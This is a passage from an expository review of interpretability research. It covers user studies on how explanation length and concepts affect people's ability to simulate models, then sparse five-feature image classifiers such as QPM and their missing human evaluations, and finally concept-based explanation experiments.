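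This ranking is less certain across the full range of lines and concepts. In the second round, going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. In the first round, the same increase in lines added 26 to 30 seconds and the same increase in concepts added 18 to 34, so a long rule set was about as slow to use as one with many concepts. Each extra line added only about a third as much time in the second round as in the first, possibly because the second round combined three tasks.

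The type of question affected response time and perceived difficulty more than the length of the explanation did. In the second round's experiments on size, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer a counterfactual question than to make a prediction, a larger increase than eight extra lines caused. On the five-point difficulty scale, an extra line added 0.05 points, an extra concept about 0.2, and a counterfactual question a full point. The number of lines alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard an explanation will be to use.

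People also rated longer rules as worse in the first round, where each extra line lowered the rating by nearly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In other studies, people found longer rules more plausible, so this dislike may depend on having to work through the rules. Lage and colleagues also warn that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they have a reason to dislike anything that slows them down.

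### Why a new concept costs more than a new line

People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when repeated conditions were written out each time than when named concepts replaced them. The researchers had expected the named concepts to save time.

The explicit versions took longer partly because every named concept needs a line to define it, which made them three lines longer on average. If each extra line added as much time as lines did in the first round, those lines would account for ten or eleven of the 12 to 15 seconds lost. At the second round's time per line, they would account for only about three of the 8 to 13 seconds. Something else must have slowed people down in the second round. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather settle a question in one long line than in two short ones.

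Readers can also skip most lines in a ten-line rule set, because a quick look shows that they don't apply to the alien in question. Participants couldn't skip any of the concepts, because the researchers made sure that they needed every one to reach the answer. An extra line therefore mostly added to the search, while an extra concept added a step to the reasoning. This makes the comparison somewhat biased against concepts, since a concept that readers could ignore would presumably add much less work. It also shows that designers should count the parts of an explanation that a person has to use for a typical case.

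The names offered little help. In one of the first round's examples, an alien counted as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing. Participants couldn't guess that from the word, so they had to remember an arbitrary link or keep looking it up. Naming a strange combination doesn't make it a chunk in Miller's sense. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) makes the same point about logical definitions of family relations such as "grandfather", where intermediate concepts help only if they already mean something to the user.

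In the second round, each named concept also appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it saved little reading. Definitions would be much more useful in a medical system that defined "fever" once and used it in thirty rules, and their disadvantage might disappear or become an advantage. Lage and colleagues propose testing both familiarity and frequency of use.

The same problem can arise in models that use few features. If a designer replaced ten measurements with three invented indices, each combining several of the measurements, users would have to learn three new definitions before they could follow a decision.

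### Slower without more mistakes

In the second round, none of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In the first round, the effects were mostly small. The two clearest were in the medical setting, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra line (p = 0.0001) and rose slightly with each extra concept (p = 0.0004). Narayanan and colleagues mention that a harder task can push people into slower, more careful thinking, which might explain the rise, but they couldn't test this with their experiments.

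The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Under those instructions, someone who finds a rule set difficult can take longer over it, so the difficulty shows up as longer response times. This fits the earlier expectation that extra length mostly slows people down if the explanation stays in view. Another ten seconds per case would hardly matter to a bank clerk who reviews three cases a day, but it could lead someone who reviews hundreds to stop reading the explanations.

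The same difficulty may lead to mistakes when time is short. In Lage and colleagues' pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate because they guessed as time ran out. The researchers expected that a time limit in the main experiments would have turned differences in response time into differences in accuracy, but they did not test this.

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) later tested the effect of time pressure using similar aliens. Participants predicted whether each alien was healthy, using advice on how strongly its traits affected its health. In one example, the fuller advice gave weights to three or four traits and the sparse advice to two. Without time pressure, people did about equally well with either. With a countdown on the screen, the sparse advice had an advantage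 in one comparison (p < 0.01), but not across all participants. Each group had only about ten people, so this is weak evidence that short explanations help most when people are in a hurry.

The same experiment tested another short form of advice, which used the same weights for every alien. Without time pressure, people predicted less accurately with it than with the fuller advice (p = 0.01). The rule behind the diagnoses relied on different traits for different aliens, so advice that was both short and fixed had to leave out some traits that people needed to predict accurately.

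There are other reasons not to rule out that length sometimes causes mistakes. In the second round's medical setting, each extra term in the recommendations lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13%. This result (p = 0.011) missed the strict threshold the researchers used, but that is not good evidence that length had no effect. They had also excluded people who failed the practice questions, who were the most likely to make errors. Accuracy did fall in the same experiment when the task was hard enough, since the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for predictions.

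### Counting the operations in a model

Lines and concepts are useful measures for rules, but a formula has neither. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wanted a measure that works for any model, so in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* they counted the operations a computer performs to run the model on one case. They expected people to take longer and make more mistakes as this number rose.

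The researchers tested three kinds of model, including decision trees. A decision tree is a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions, such as whether *a* is below 50, which the reader follows until a branch ends in an answer. The researchers counted three operations for each question: reading a value, checking whether the branch has ended, and making the comparison. Reaching the end adds two more, so a path with *d* questions takes 3*d* + 2 operations.

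One of their example trees uses only two features, *a* and *b*. When *a* = −80 and *b* = 200, the reader answers five questions, which takes 17 operations. When *a* = −64 and *b* = 115, the reader answers ten questions, which takes 32 operations, almost twice as many. A tree can test the same feature many times with different thresholds, so limiting the number of features doesn't limit how many questions the reader has to answer.

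The second kind of model, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

Output = 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

An output of 0.5 or more means "yes". Participants received a worksheet with a blank for every product and every sum, and could type the last formula into a search engine. They could have skipped that formula, since the output is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. A model can therefore contain more operations than an observant person needs to do.

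The third kind was a small neural network, which feeds the results of some sums into further sums. In one example with only two inputs, participants had to calculate seven weighted sums in three stages.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people with at least a high school education through Prolific, another website for paid studies. They analysed the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had really tried. Each participant worked with one model of each kind. For each, they calculated the model's output for one case, then decided what the output would be after a small change to one input, with their earlier working still on screen. The invented data had two, three or five inputs and were simple enough for every model to classify perfectly, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results.

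| Model | First output correct | Output after change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. People did clearly better with decision trees than with either of the other models. With the neural network, their answers after the change were no better than chance (p = 0.78). The gap between logistic regression and the neural network on the first output was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar.

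Participants took longer as the number of operations increased, most clearly for the first output, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a single network. The researchers dropped a planned set of models with ten inputs after pilot studies showed how long the work took.

The evidence that accuracy falls as the number of operations rises is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When they looked at each kind of model separately, Slack and colleagues found a clear decline only for decision trees, and they judged this from graphs. All 15 of the statistical tests they report compare people's answers with chance or one kind of model with another, and none tests the effect of the operation count.

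The differences between the kinds of model also don't show whether more steps make a model harder to interpret, because the kind of step changes too. A neural network takes more operations than a decision tree, but it also gives people a page of decimals instead of a diagram. Someone who can follow arrows easily may still make mistakes when multiplying −85 by −2.42. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a very large tree or a very small network, so that both kinds of model took a similar number of operations.

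Logistic regression is the closest of the three to the flat-price formula, and here more inputs meant more products to calculate. Yet accuracy showed no clear trend between two inputs and five. People may handle five features about as well as two when a worksheet guides them through each step. But Slack and colleagues point out that the range of counts was small, and that some participants may not have understood the task, which would hide any effect of length. The experiment therefore doesn't support a sharp limit below five features, but it can't rule one out.

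Researchers still use this kind of test. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants worked out which move a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They all saw the same tree, so the study can't show whether a shorter tree would have been easier.

### Choosing what to make smaller

Even among models of the same kind, different measures of size can lead to different choices of model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, instead searched for the model that people could follow fastest. They trained 500 decision trees on each of two datasets and kept those that were accurate enough. Machine learning researchers then predicted the outputs of a few trees, and a program used their response times to choose which tree to test next.

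The search led to the tree with the fewest branching points and endpoints and the shortest paths for data on whether mushrooms were poisonous, but to the tree with the fewest features for census data on who earned more than $50,000 a year. The evidence is thin because there were only ten rounds of testing per dataset and the participants were experts, who may not read trees as lay people do. The team had first tried Mechanical Turk workers, but their response times varied too much for the search to be affordable. Still, a designer who minimised the number of features in both cases would have used a measure that matched people's speed for the census data but not for the mushroom data.

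## Image classifiers built to use five features per class

Since 2022, Thomas Norrenbrock, Bodo Rosenhahn and colleagues at Leibniz University Hannover have built a series of image classifiers that recognise each class by about five features. They fix this number in advance, and the network learns features that work within the limit. The limit reduces accuracy only slightly and makes the last step of the model's calculation short enough to check by hand. There is much less evidence that the limit helps people understand the model.

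### Why the total has to be small too

ResNet-50, a standard network for this task, turns a photograph into 2,048 features. Each starts as a feature map, a coarse grid over the photograph with high values where the network detects that feature. The network averages each grid into a single number. It then scores each class by multiplying the 2,048 numbers by that class's weights and adding the results. For 200 bird species, that takes 409,600 weights.

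The simplest way to shorten this sum is to leave the network as it is and allow each class only a few weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues tried this with a program called glm-saga, limiting each class to five features. Accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 86.6% to 78.0%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell from 76.1% to 58.0%. The bird model also used 809 different features across all its classes, and anyone who wanted to understand the whole classifier would have to learn them all.

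Explanations that use few features per class can also be uninformative. One publicly available version of ResNet-50 has features so specialised that glm-saga reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with an average of 1.1 features per class. Explaining why this model labelled a photograph a Doberman would amount to saying that its Doberman detector is active.

The group's first model, the SLDD-Model, therefore used only 50 features in total and an average of five per class. Because there were fewer features than bird species, some species had to share features. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn introduced the model in their 2022 paper *Take 5*. They first trained an ordinary network with a penalty for strongly active features that focus on the same part of the image. They then selected 50 features, computed a small set of weights, and trained the network further with those weights fixed so that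 the features could adapt to their assigned classes. The model's accuracy on birds was 84.5%.

The SLDD-Model's weights could take any value, so its five features could matter very unequally. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) measured how much of each decision came from its most important feature. For the SLDD-Model on birds, the average was 47%, whereas five equally important features would contribute 20% each. In Q-SENN, their second model, a feature can only count for a class, count against it, or not count, and all nonzero weights have the same size. The most important feature's share fell to 30%, and more of the features behaved like on/off switches. The number of features per species still varied widely, with five only the average.

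### How QPM assigns the features

The third model, QPM, gives every class exactly five features, all with equal weight and all counting in favour. Its name, Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, refers to the kind of optimisation problem that determines the assignment. For the bird photographs, Norrenbrock and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. They train an ordinary network on the photographs, with the same penalty for features that focus on the same place.
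2. A program selects 50 of the 2,048 features and assigns five of them to each species.
3. They train the network further with the assignment fixed, so that each feature adapts to the species that share it.

The second step starts from a table of correlations. For each feature *d* and class *c*, the number *a*(*c*,*d*) expresses how closely the feature's value tracks whether a photograph shows that class. The program has two kinds of yes-or-no choice to make. It sets *s*(*d*) to 1 if feature *d* is among the 50, and *w*(*c*,*d*) to 1 if class *c* uses feature *d*. It looks for the choices that maximise

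Z = Σ *a*(*c*,*d*) *w*(*c*,*d*) *s*(*d*) − Σ *r*(*d*,*d′*) *s*(*d*) *s*(*d′*) + Σ *b*(*d*) *s*(*d*)

The first sum rewards assigning each class features that predict it well. The second subtracts a penalty *r* for each pair of selected features that respond to mostly the same classes. The third adds a small bonus *b* for features that focus on one spot in the image. The program must select exactly 50 features and assign each class a unique set of five.

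For the birds, this makes more than 400,000 yes-or-no choices, too many for the program to find the perfect solution. The researchers simplified the problem slightly and usually solved it in under four hours. Spending three days on the full problem gave a solution that scored about 0.5% higher on Z, but the finished classifier was no more accurate.

After the third step, the whole final calculation is

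**y** = **W** **f**

Here **f** is the list of 50 feature values for a photograph, **y** is the list of 200 species scores, and **W** is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each species and a column for each feature. Each row has five ones, so a species' score is the sum of its five features, and the model chooses the species with the highest score. Each feature adds the same amount to the score of every species it is assigned to, which pushes the feature, during the third step, towards something those species have in common.

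QPM can't count a feature against a class. Norrenbrock and colleagues think positive evidence is generally easier to interpret, but they acknowledge that relying on it alone can make a model less compact. If every class of bird except one had a black beak, a model would be more compact if it counted a black beak against the exception rather than in favour of all the others.

### Two cowbirds

The bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird are dark birds that look very similar. People described each photograph in the bird collection using a list of 312 attributes, and their descriptions of these two species are almost identical. The main difference is the bronzed cowbird's red eye. In one trained QPM, the two species share four features, and the bronzed cowbird's fifth feature responds to the red eye, although nobody trained the network specifically to detect it.

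The table shows the calculation for two photographs of a bronzed cowbird, with invented feature values.

| Feature | Bronzed row of **W** | Shiny row of **W** | Value, eye visible | Value, eye hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red eye | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Shared feature A | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared feature B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shared feature C | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Shared feature D | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
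| Shiny cowbird's own feature | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Bronzed cowbird score** | | | **8.9** | **6.6** |
| **Shiny cowbird score** | | | **6.8** | **6.8** |

The four shared features add 6.5 to both scores, so they make no difference to which species wins. What remains is

*y*(bronzed) − *y*(shiny) = *f*(red eye) − *f*(shiny cowbird's own feature)

The model scores the bronzed cowbird 2.1 higher than the shiny cowbird when the eye is visible, but 0.2 lower when the eye is hidden, which makes its classification wrong. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe the red eye as the feature that separates the two species, but every species has exactly five features, so the shiny cowbird must also have one that the bronzed cowbird lacks.

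The best argument for this design is that a person can find out what separates two classes by comparing two short rows, before the model classifies any new photographs. The comparison also accurately reflects the model's calculation, because the model uses only the five features shown for each class.

The model's mistakes also follow from the explanation. On real photographs of bronzed cowbirds, QPM was right when the red eye was visible but sometimes chose the shiny cowbird when it wasn't. A QPM trained on ImageNet distinguished Dobermans from Rottweilers only by their head features, and sometimes confused them when the head was hidden or at an awkward angle. The black and tan coonhound has both of these head features, so the model could also confuse it with either breed when little besides the head was visible.

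A designer can also use the explanation to improve the model. TravelingBirds is a version of the bird collection in which each species always appears against the same type of background during training but against random backgrounds in the test, so a model that learns the backgrounds will do badly. A designer who notices that a feature responds to the background can adjust the bonus *b* to favour features near the centre of the image. This adjustment raised QPM's test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.9%.

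The design makes only the final sum transparent. A deep network still computes each of the five features from the pixels, and the explanation doesn't show how. Users see a heat map of where each feature is active, usually across several example photographs, and have to work out what it detects.

Pairs like the cowbirds are also rare. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report in *CHiQPM* that only 0.13% of species pairs in QPM share all but one of their features, or about 26 of 19,900 pairs. Two species with no features in common have ten between them, so comparing them takes more work than reading either explanation alone.

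CHiQPM, the group's fourth model, makes such close pairs more common. The program identifies the pairs of classes that are most similar in the ordinary network, and the final assignment must contain at least that many pairs that share all but one feature. At the usual setting, the 200 bird species must include at least 100 such pairs.

CHiQPM can also answer with a group of species instead of a single one. It orders the features it finds in a photograph from strongest to weakest, and each one narrows down the possible species. In one photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the eye was pale and hard to see. The two strongest features narrowed the options to five species of black bird, and the model answered with a group of black birds because it had too little evidence to separate them. This is probably more useful to a person checking the result than a confident wrong answer.

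CHiQPM's groups become much larger when the model must rarely be wrong. If the group has to contain the correct species 88% of the time, CHiQPM's groups average 1.22 species, close to the 1.16 of a standard method that ignores the features. At 95%, CHiQPM's groups average 9.05 species, compared with 2.41 for the standard method.

### What the limit costs in accuracy

The researchers held accuracy constant in the flat-price experiments, so the results don't show how much limiting the number of features would reduce accuracy in a harder task. For these classifiers, the reduction is small. The table shows the percentage of test photographs that each model classified correctly, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network.

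| Model | Features in total | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| glm-saga, no further training | 807 to 1,627 | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 on average | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 on average | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| QPM with ten per class | 50 | 10 | 85.7 | 92.1 | 74.5 |
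| CHiQPM | 50 | 5 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

QPM is 1.5 percentage points less accurate on birds than the ordinary network, which means about 87 more mistakes in roughly 5,800 test photographs. With four other underlying networks, the loss is between 1.9 and 2.7 points. The comparison with glm-saga shows that five features picked from a finished network are a poor basis for a decision, but that with further training a network can learn to put most of the useful information into five.

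Using ten features per class instead of five recovers less than half of the lost accuracy on birds and all of it on cars. The total number of features may matter more. When Norrenbrock and colleagues raised Q-SENN's total from 50 to 202 but kept five per class, its accuracy on birds rose from 84.7% to 86.4%, almost as high as the ordinary network's. They consider QPM's gain from having more than 50 features negligible, perhaps because QPM's optimisation makes better use of the features it has.

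This makes the limit of five features per class easy to justify on accuracy alone. The limit on the total number of features could reduce accuracy more, and it doesn't shorten the explanation of any single decision.

Using fewer features can also improve accuracy. In the TravelingBirds test, QPM got 64.7% right before the adjustment for central features, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary network. Q-SENN's accuracy in this test rose as the researchers reduced the number of features. They suggest that a small model can't learn all the misleading links between species and backgrounds, so it has to rely on more general features. This is a good reason to limit features, but the benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the explanations.

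### Computed scores and the missing user study

The group mainly cites Miller to justify using five features, but it has come to claim more than Miller tested. The Q-SENN paper describes five features as "easy for all humans to follow". *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller for the claim that people can comfortably process up to five concepts at once. None of Miller's participants had to follow a decision or interpret a heat map. *MonoQPM* also gives a better reason for the limit, which is that allowing more features per class does not significantly improve accuracy.

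Q-SENN also points out that researchers commonly measure interpretability by a model's complexity, and cites Slack and colleagues' experiment on operation counts. That experiment offers little support for a limit of five features, because it didn't compare five inputs with any larger number.

The main texts of the Q-SENN, QPM, CHiQPM and MonoQPM papers report no experiment in which people used the classifiers, and neither do QPM's appendices on limitations, failure cases and features with several meanings. A user study could still exist elsewhere in the group's work, which also includes *Take 5* and two papers from 2026: *DINO-QPM*, which adapts large pre-trained vision networks to the same design, and *IQPM*, on invariant features. Norrenbrock and colleagues write in the Q-SENN paper that experiments with human subjects are "required to actually measure the interpretability for humans".

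In place of such experiments, the researchers compute scores for properties that they expect to help people. In the QPM paper, these include:

- **Diversity:** whether the features of a class focus on different parts of the image.
- **Class-independence:** how much of a feature's activity comes from classes other than its main one.
- **Contrastiveness:** how cleanly a feature's values separate into "on" and "off".
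- **Structural grounding:** whether species that people describe as similar also have similar features in the model.

A model can score highly on some of these properties and still be hard to interpret, although the properties are plausible and the scores make models easy to compare. PIP-Net, another image classifier, scores over 99% for both diversity and contrastiveness on birds, even though Norrenbrock and colleagues criticise its features for detecting whole classes. The ordinary network uses 2,048 features per class and scores 98% for class-independence, slightly more than QPM.

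The scores are also no reason to prefer five features per class to ten. Norrenbrock and colleagues report these percentages for the bird photographs.

| Score | Ordinary network | QPM, five per class | QPM, ten per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 57.7 | 90.1 | 95.8 |
| Class-independence | 98.0 | 97.0 | 98.1 |
| Contrastiveness | 74.4 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| Structural grounding | 34.0 | 47.9 | 52.3 |

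The ten-feature version does better on three scores and about equally well on the fourth. Part of this advantage may come from how the scores are calculated. The diversity score uses only five features even when a class has ten. Two species with ten features each can share up to 90% of them, compared with 80% for species with five, which makes a high structural grounding score easier to reach. Even so, these measures don't show that five features are easier for people than ten.

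Structural grounding is the only one of the four that uses human judgments, and CHiQPM improves most on it, reaching 75%. But the people who made those judgments described photographs of birds and never saw an explanation. Their descriptions can show that the model groups species much as people do, but not that anyone can predict how it will classify a new photograph.

The claim that QPM's mistakes are predictable concerns forward simulation and would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show people the cowbird explanation, then a photograph with the eye hidden, and ask which species the model will choose. They could repeat this with three, five and ten features per class, although the features would also differ between versions. The five- and ten-feature versions differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so participants would have little reason to trust one more than the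 other.

### One feature, several meanings

Saying that a class has five features also assumes that each feature stands for one thing. In the QPM that separates the cowbirds by eye colour, the "red eye" feature fits its name only when the model is comparing similar birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues checked how strongly the feature responds to eyes that people had labelled red. For the two cowbirds alone, a red eye raised the feature's value by almost four times its average. Across all the species, most of that effect disappeared, because the feature also responds to other things in birds that look nothing like a cowbird.

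Researchers call such features polysemantic because they have several meanings. They arise easily in QPM because many classes share each feature. On ImageNet, QPM describes each of 1,000 classes with five of 50 features, so the average feature belongs to 100 classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues note in the MonoQPM paper that no human could name one concept that is equally important to 100 classes. A feature with two meanings does the model little harm in training as long as the meanings belong to very different classes. If a feature responds to both gulls and sparrows, a photograph of a gull will raise the scores of some sparrow classes, but their other features will usually keep the model from choosing them.

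MonoQPM splits the features of a finished QPM into separate concepts. For each feature, it records which parts of the network were active for each correctly classified training photograph from the classes that share the feature. It then compresses each record into a single number and looks for clusters. If the photographs form two clear clusters, the network probably arrives at the feature in two different ways, and MonoQPM treats them as two concepts. It chooses the number of clusters using a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones.

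With ResNet-50, Norrenbrock and colleagues found an average of 2.58 concepts per feature on birds, 2.38 on cars and 4.93 on ImageNet. The bird classifier's 50 features therefore contain about 129 concepts, and the ImageNet classifier's 50 contain almost 250. Five typical bird features together contain about 13 concepts.

There is good evidence that these splits reflect real distinctions in the network. When QPM was trained on a mixture of bird and car photographs, it used many of the same features for both. Birds and cars have almost nothing in common except colour, so such a feature must have at least two meanings. MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars perfectly, without being given information about which was which. Splitting the features also makes the model's scores more useful. When one standard method is used to form groups of ImageNet classes that contain the correct class 88%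 of the time, MonoQPM's groups are 66% as large as QPM's.

The exact number of concepts per feature is less certain. On birds, other criteria for choosing the number of clusters gave averages from 2.47 to 3.37. Switching the underlying network to Inception-v3 gave 3.58. When the researchers grouped the photographs by how a separate vision network represented them, the average was about 4.2. Some of the splits also make no practical difference, for example when two concepts belong to exactly the same classes.

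These distinctions are also the network's, and may not match the ones people make. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe a feature that responds to both black and brown. The network detects the two colours separately, but a person might call both "dark". In other cases, the researchers could not tell from the photographs whether a feature responded to the eyes of all its birds or to something different in each group. A person might therefore have to learn fewer than 13 meanings for five features, or might be unable to name some of them.

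Automatic naming of features is not yet reliable. The Q-SENN paper used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to pick the best description for each feature from the 312 attributes in the bird collection. It then ranked the attributes by how closely people's labels matched the feature. CLIP's choice ranked 43rd on average, compared with the 156th place expected from guessing. Some features may match nothing on the list, and a feature with several meanings has no single correct name.

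How much this matters depends on the person's task. Someone reading about a single species may still need only about five meanings, because MonoQPM can show which concept of each feature applies. For the western gull, it displays the relevant concept of each of the five features and lists the others separately. But someone using the original QPM who has learned from the cowbirds that a feature means "red eye" will be misled when the same feature is active for a very different bird.

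Reducing the total number of features can make this problem worse. MonoQPM varied both the total number of features and the number per class, and generally found more concepts per feature when each feature served more classes. With five features per class, a bird classifier with 50 features in total has 20 species per feature, and one with 25 would have 40. People would have half as many features to learn in the smaller model, but each feature would probably have more meanings. Using ten features per class instead of five would also double the number of species that share each feature, which gives some support to keeping the number per class low.

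## How many visual concepts people can use

Some explanations of image classifiers consist of concepts, which are properties with familiar names, such as "bed" or "striped chest". Researchers have tested such explanations on people with different numbers of concepts. The main papers on the five-feature classifiers do not report a test like this. When people had to look for more concepts in a photograph, they took longer and found a smaller share of them, but predictions based on what they found were about as accurate. The researchers recommended a limit of 32 concepts, mostly because of participants' stated preferences, and others now cite that limit. A later experiment suggests that people's trust in a model depends less on how many concepts it lists than on whether those concepts are in the picture.

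### Finding concepts and adding them up

To predict a classifier's output from a list of concepts, a person has to decide whether each concept is in the picture and then combine the answers into a prediction. In the flat-price experiments, the screen showed every value, so participants only had to combine them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people find the concepts and had a computer combine the answers.

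They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. For each kind, they fitted a formula that predicts the network's output from the objects people had labelled in a large collection of photographs.

The instructions to participants explained one such formula, for golf courses. The score starts at 3.71. Grass in the photograph adds 2.61, sky adds 1.85 and a person adds 1.03. A building subtracts 1.94, a wall 1.75 and a road 0.87.

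With the golf course formula, a photograph with grass and sky but none of the other four concepts scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17. A photograph with a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass or wall, scores 3.78 with that formula and 5.83 with the street formula, so the network more likely chose "street".

The network computes with its own learned features, and these formulas only approximate the result. The experiment therefore varied how many features participants saw, but not how many the network used.

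The participants were 125 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw photographs with a checklist of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could find. Below the checklist, they saw the formulas for four possible scenes, which were labelled only with letters so that nobody could answer from a scene's name. The screen recalculated all four scores after every tick. Participants then chose the scene they thought the network would predict. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each of the four scenes.

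The researchers used only photographs for which a correctly completed checklist would give the network's actual choice the highest score. If another scene scored highest, the participant must have ticked an item wrongly or missed one.

The numbers 8, 16 and 32 refer to the concepts on the whole checklist, which the four formulas shared. A single formula could use far fewer. In a practice example with 11 concepts, one formula used only two. The numbers are therefore closer to a total feature count than to a count per class, and can't be compared directly with a limit of five features per class.

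### Longer checklists

The table shows the results. "Concepts found" is the average share of the concepts in a photograph that participants ticked.

| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Concepts found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
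| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

People with longer checklists spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept. Dividing the median times by the number of concepts gives about 2.2 seconds per concept for the shortest list and 1.4 for the longest. Part of the decline in concepts found may therefore come from haste or boredom. People in the 32-concept group saw only five photographs each, while those in the other groups saw ten, because the researchers found that ten made the study too long and overwhelming. The 32-concept group might have done worse with all ten.

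The extra concepts may also have been harder to find. The 32-concept checklist for street scenes included buckets, spotlights, awnings and pedestals as well as sky and road. People can easily miss a bucket in a street photograph, even with a short list. Ramaswamy and colleagues report only an average for each list, so their results don't show whether people missed more large, obvious things when the list was longer. *UFO* (2023), a later method from the same Princeton laboratory, can be adjusted to produce more understandable explanations, which tend to use larger concepts that a network can learn more easily. An experimenter could separate the effect of list length from that of harder concepts by including the same eight concepts in lists of different lengths.

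The measure also doesn't account for concepts that people ticked by mistake. Someone who ticked every box would have scored 100%, and the researchers don't report how often people ticked concepts that weren't there.

People missed more concepts in the longer lists, but their predictions hardly changed, partly because most concepts in a long formula have little influence. In an example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, 37 concepts explain why the network labelled a photograph a bedroom. A bed adds 4.2 to the score, while a flower subtracts only 0.1, so a person who finds the bed but misses the flower will still get nearly the right score. The added information in a longer list can also make up for a mistake.

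The other reason is that participants with a long list had no more arithmetic to do. For the three groups with concepts, the researchers calculated the accuracy in the table from the scene that scored highest after the participant's ticks, not from the participant's own final answer. People's observations were therefore about equally useful with 8 and 32 concepts when a computer combined them. If participants had had to add up 32 decimals for each of four scenes, they would probably have done much worse with the long list, as people did with the eight-feature formula in the flat-price experiments.

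None of the explanations worked very well. People scored about 64% with the concepts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four scenes, but they scored 60% with example photographs, which took less time. That difference is small for groups of this size, given standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the concepts offered little or no advantage over the examples.

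### Where the limit of 32 comes from

In the second part of the study, participants chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. They saw sample explanations and a bar chart showing how often formulas with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts agreed with the network. The longer formulas agreed more often, so participants had to weigh simplicity against correctness.

| Preferred number of concepts | Share of participants |
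|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 12% |
| Up to 8 | 28% |
| Up to 16 | 33% |
| Up to 32 | 21% |
| Up to 64 | 6% |

Some participants wanted less to read, and one wrote "the lesser, the better". Others chose 32 concepts because that was more correct, or 16 because adding more brought only a small improvement. These choices therefore depended on this particular bar chart. If four concepts had agreed with the network almost as often as 64, more people would probably have chosen four.

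Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend limiting explanations to 32 concepts because 94% of participants preferred 32 or fewer. But 73% preferred 16 or fewer, so the same answers could support a limit of 16. Nobody completed a checklist with more than 32 concepts, and the share of concepts found fell more between 8 and 16 than between 16 and 32. The results therefore give no evidence that people cope well up to 32 concepts and much worse beyond that.

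The recommendation makes more sense given the methods researchers were using at the time, which drew on 112, 660 or even 1,197 concepts. It is hard to imagine anyone checking a photograph for that many. The researchers also note that other users may have different preferences. For example, a developer looking for faults in a model might accept a longer explanation if it were more correct.

Later researchers have drawn different limits from this study. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) places explanations with up to eight concepts in the best range for human accuracy. That claim relies on the difference between 64.8% and 63.6%, which is too small to mean much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) kept 22 concepts for diagnosing skin conditions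 but put them in a scrollable list so users would see fewer at first.

Other designers count the concepts behind each class. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced the "number of effective concepts", the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class. It argues that using fewer concepts makes decisions more interpretable because people can recognise an object from several important visual features. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models that average about 30 concepts per class, six times as many as in the five-feature classifiers. With many classes, such a model could use hundreds of concepts in total, far more than anyone in the Princeton experiment had to look for.

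### Letting the model do the adding

A concept bottleneck model classifies a picture in two steps. It first scores the picture on each concept, then uses only those scores, usually in a weighted sum, to choose a class. If the model misses the stripes on a sparrow's chest, the user can switch "striped chest" on, and the model recalculates its answer. The user only has to recognise concepts, as in the Princeton experiment, while the model combines them.

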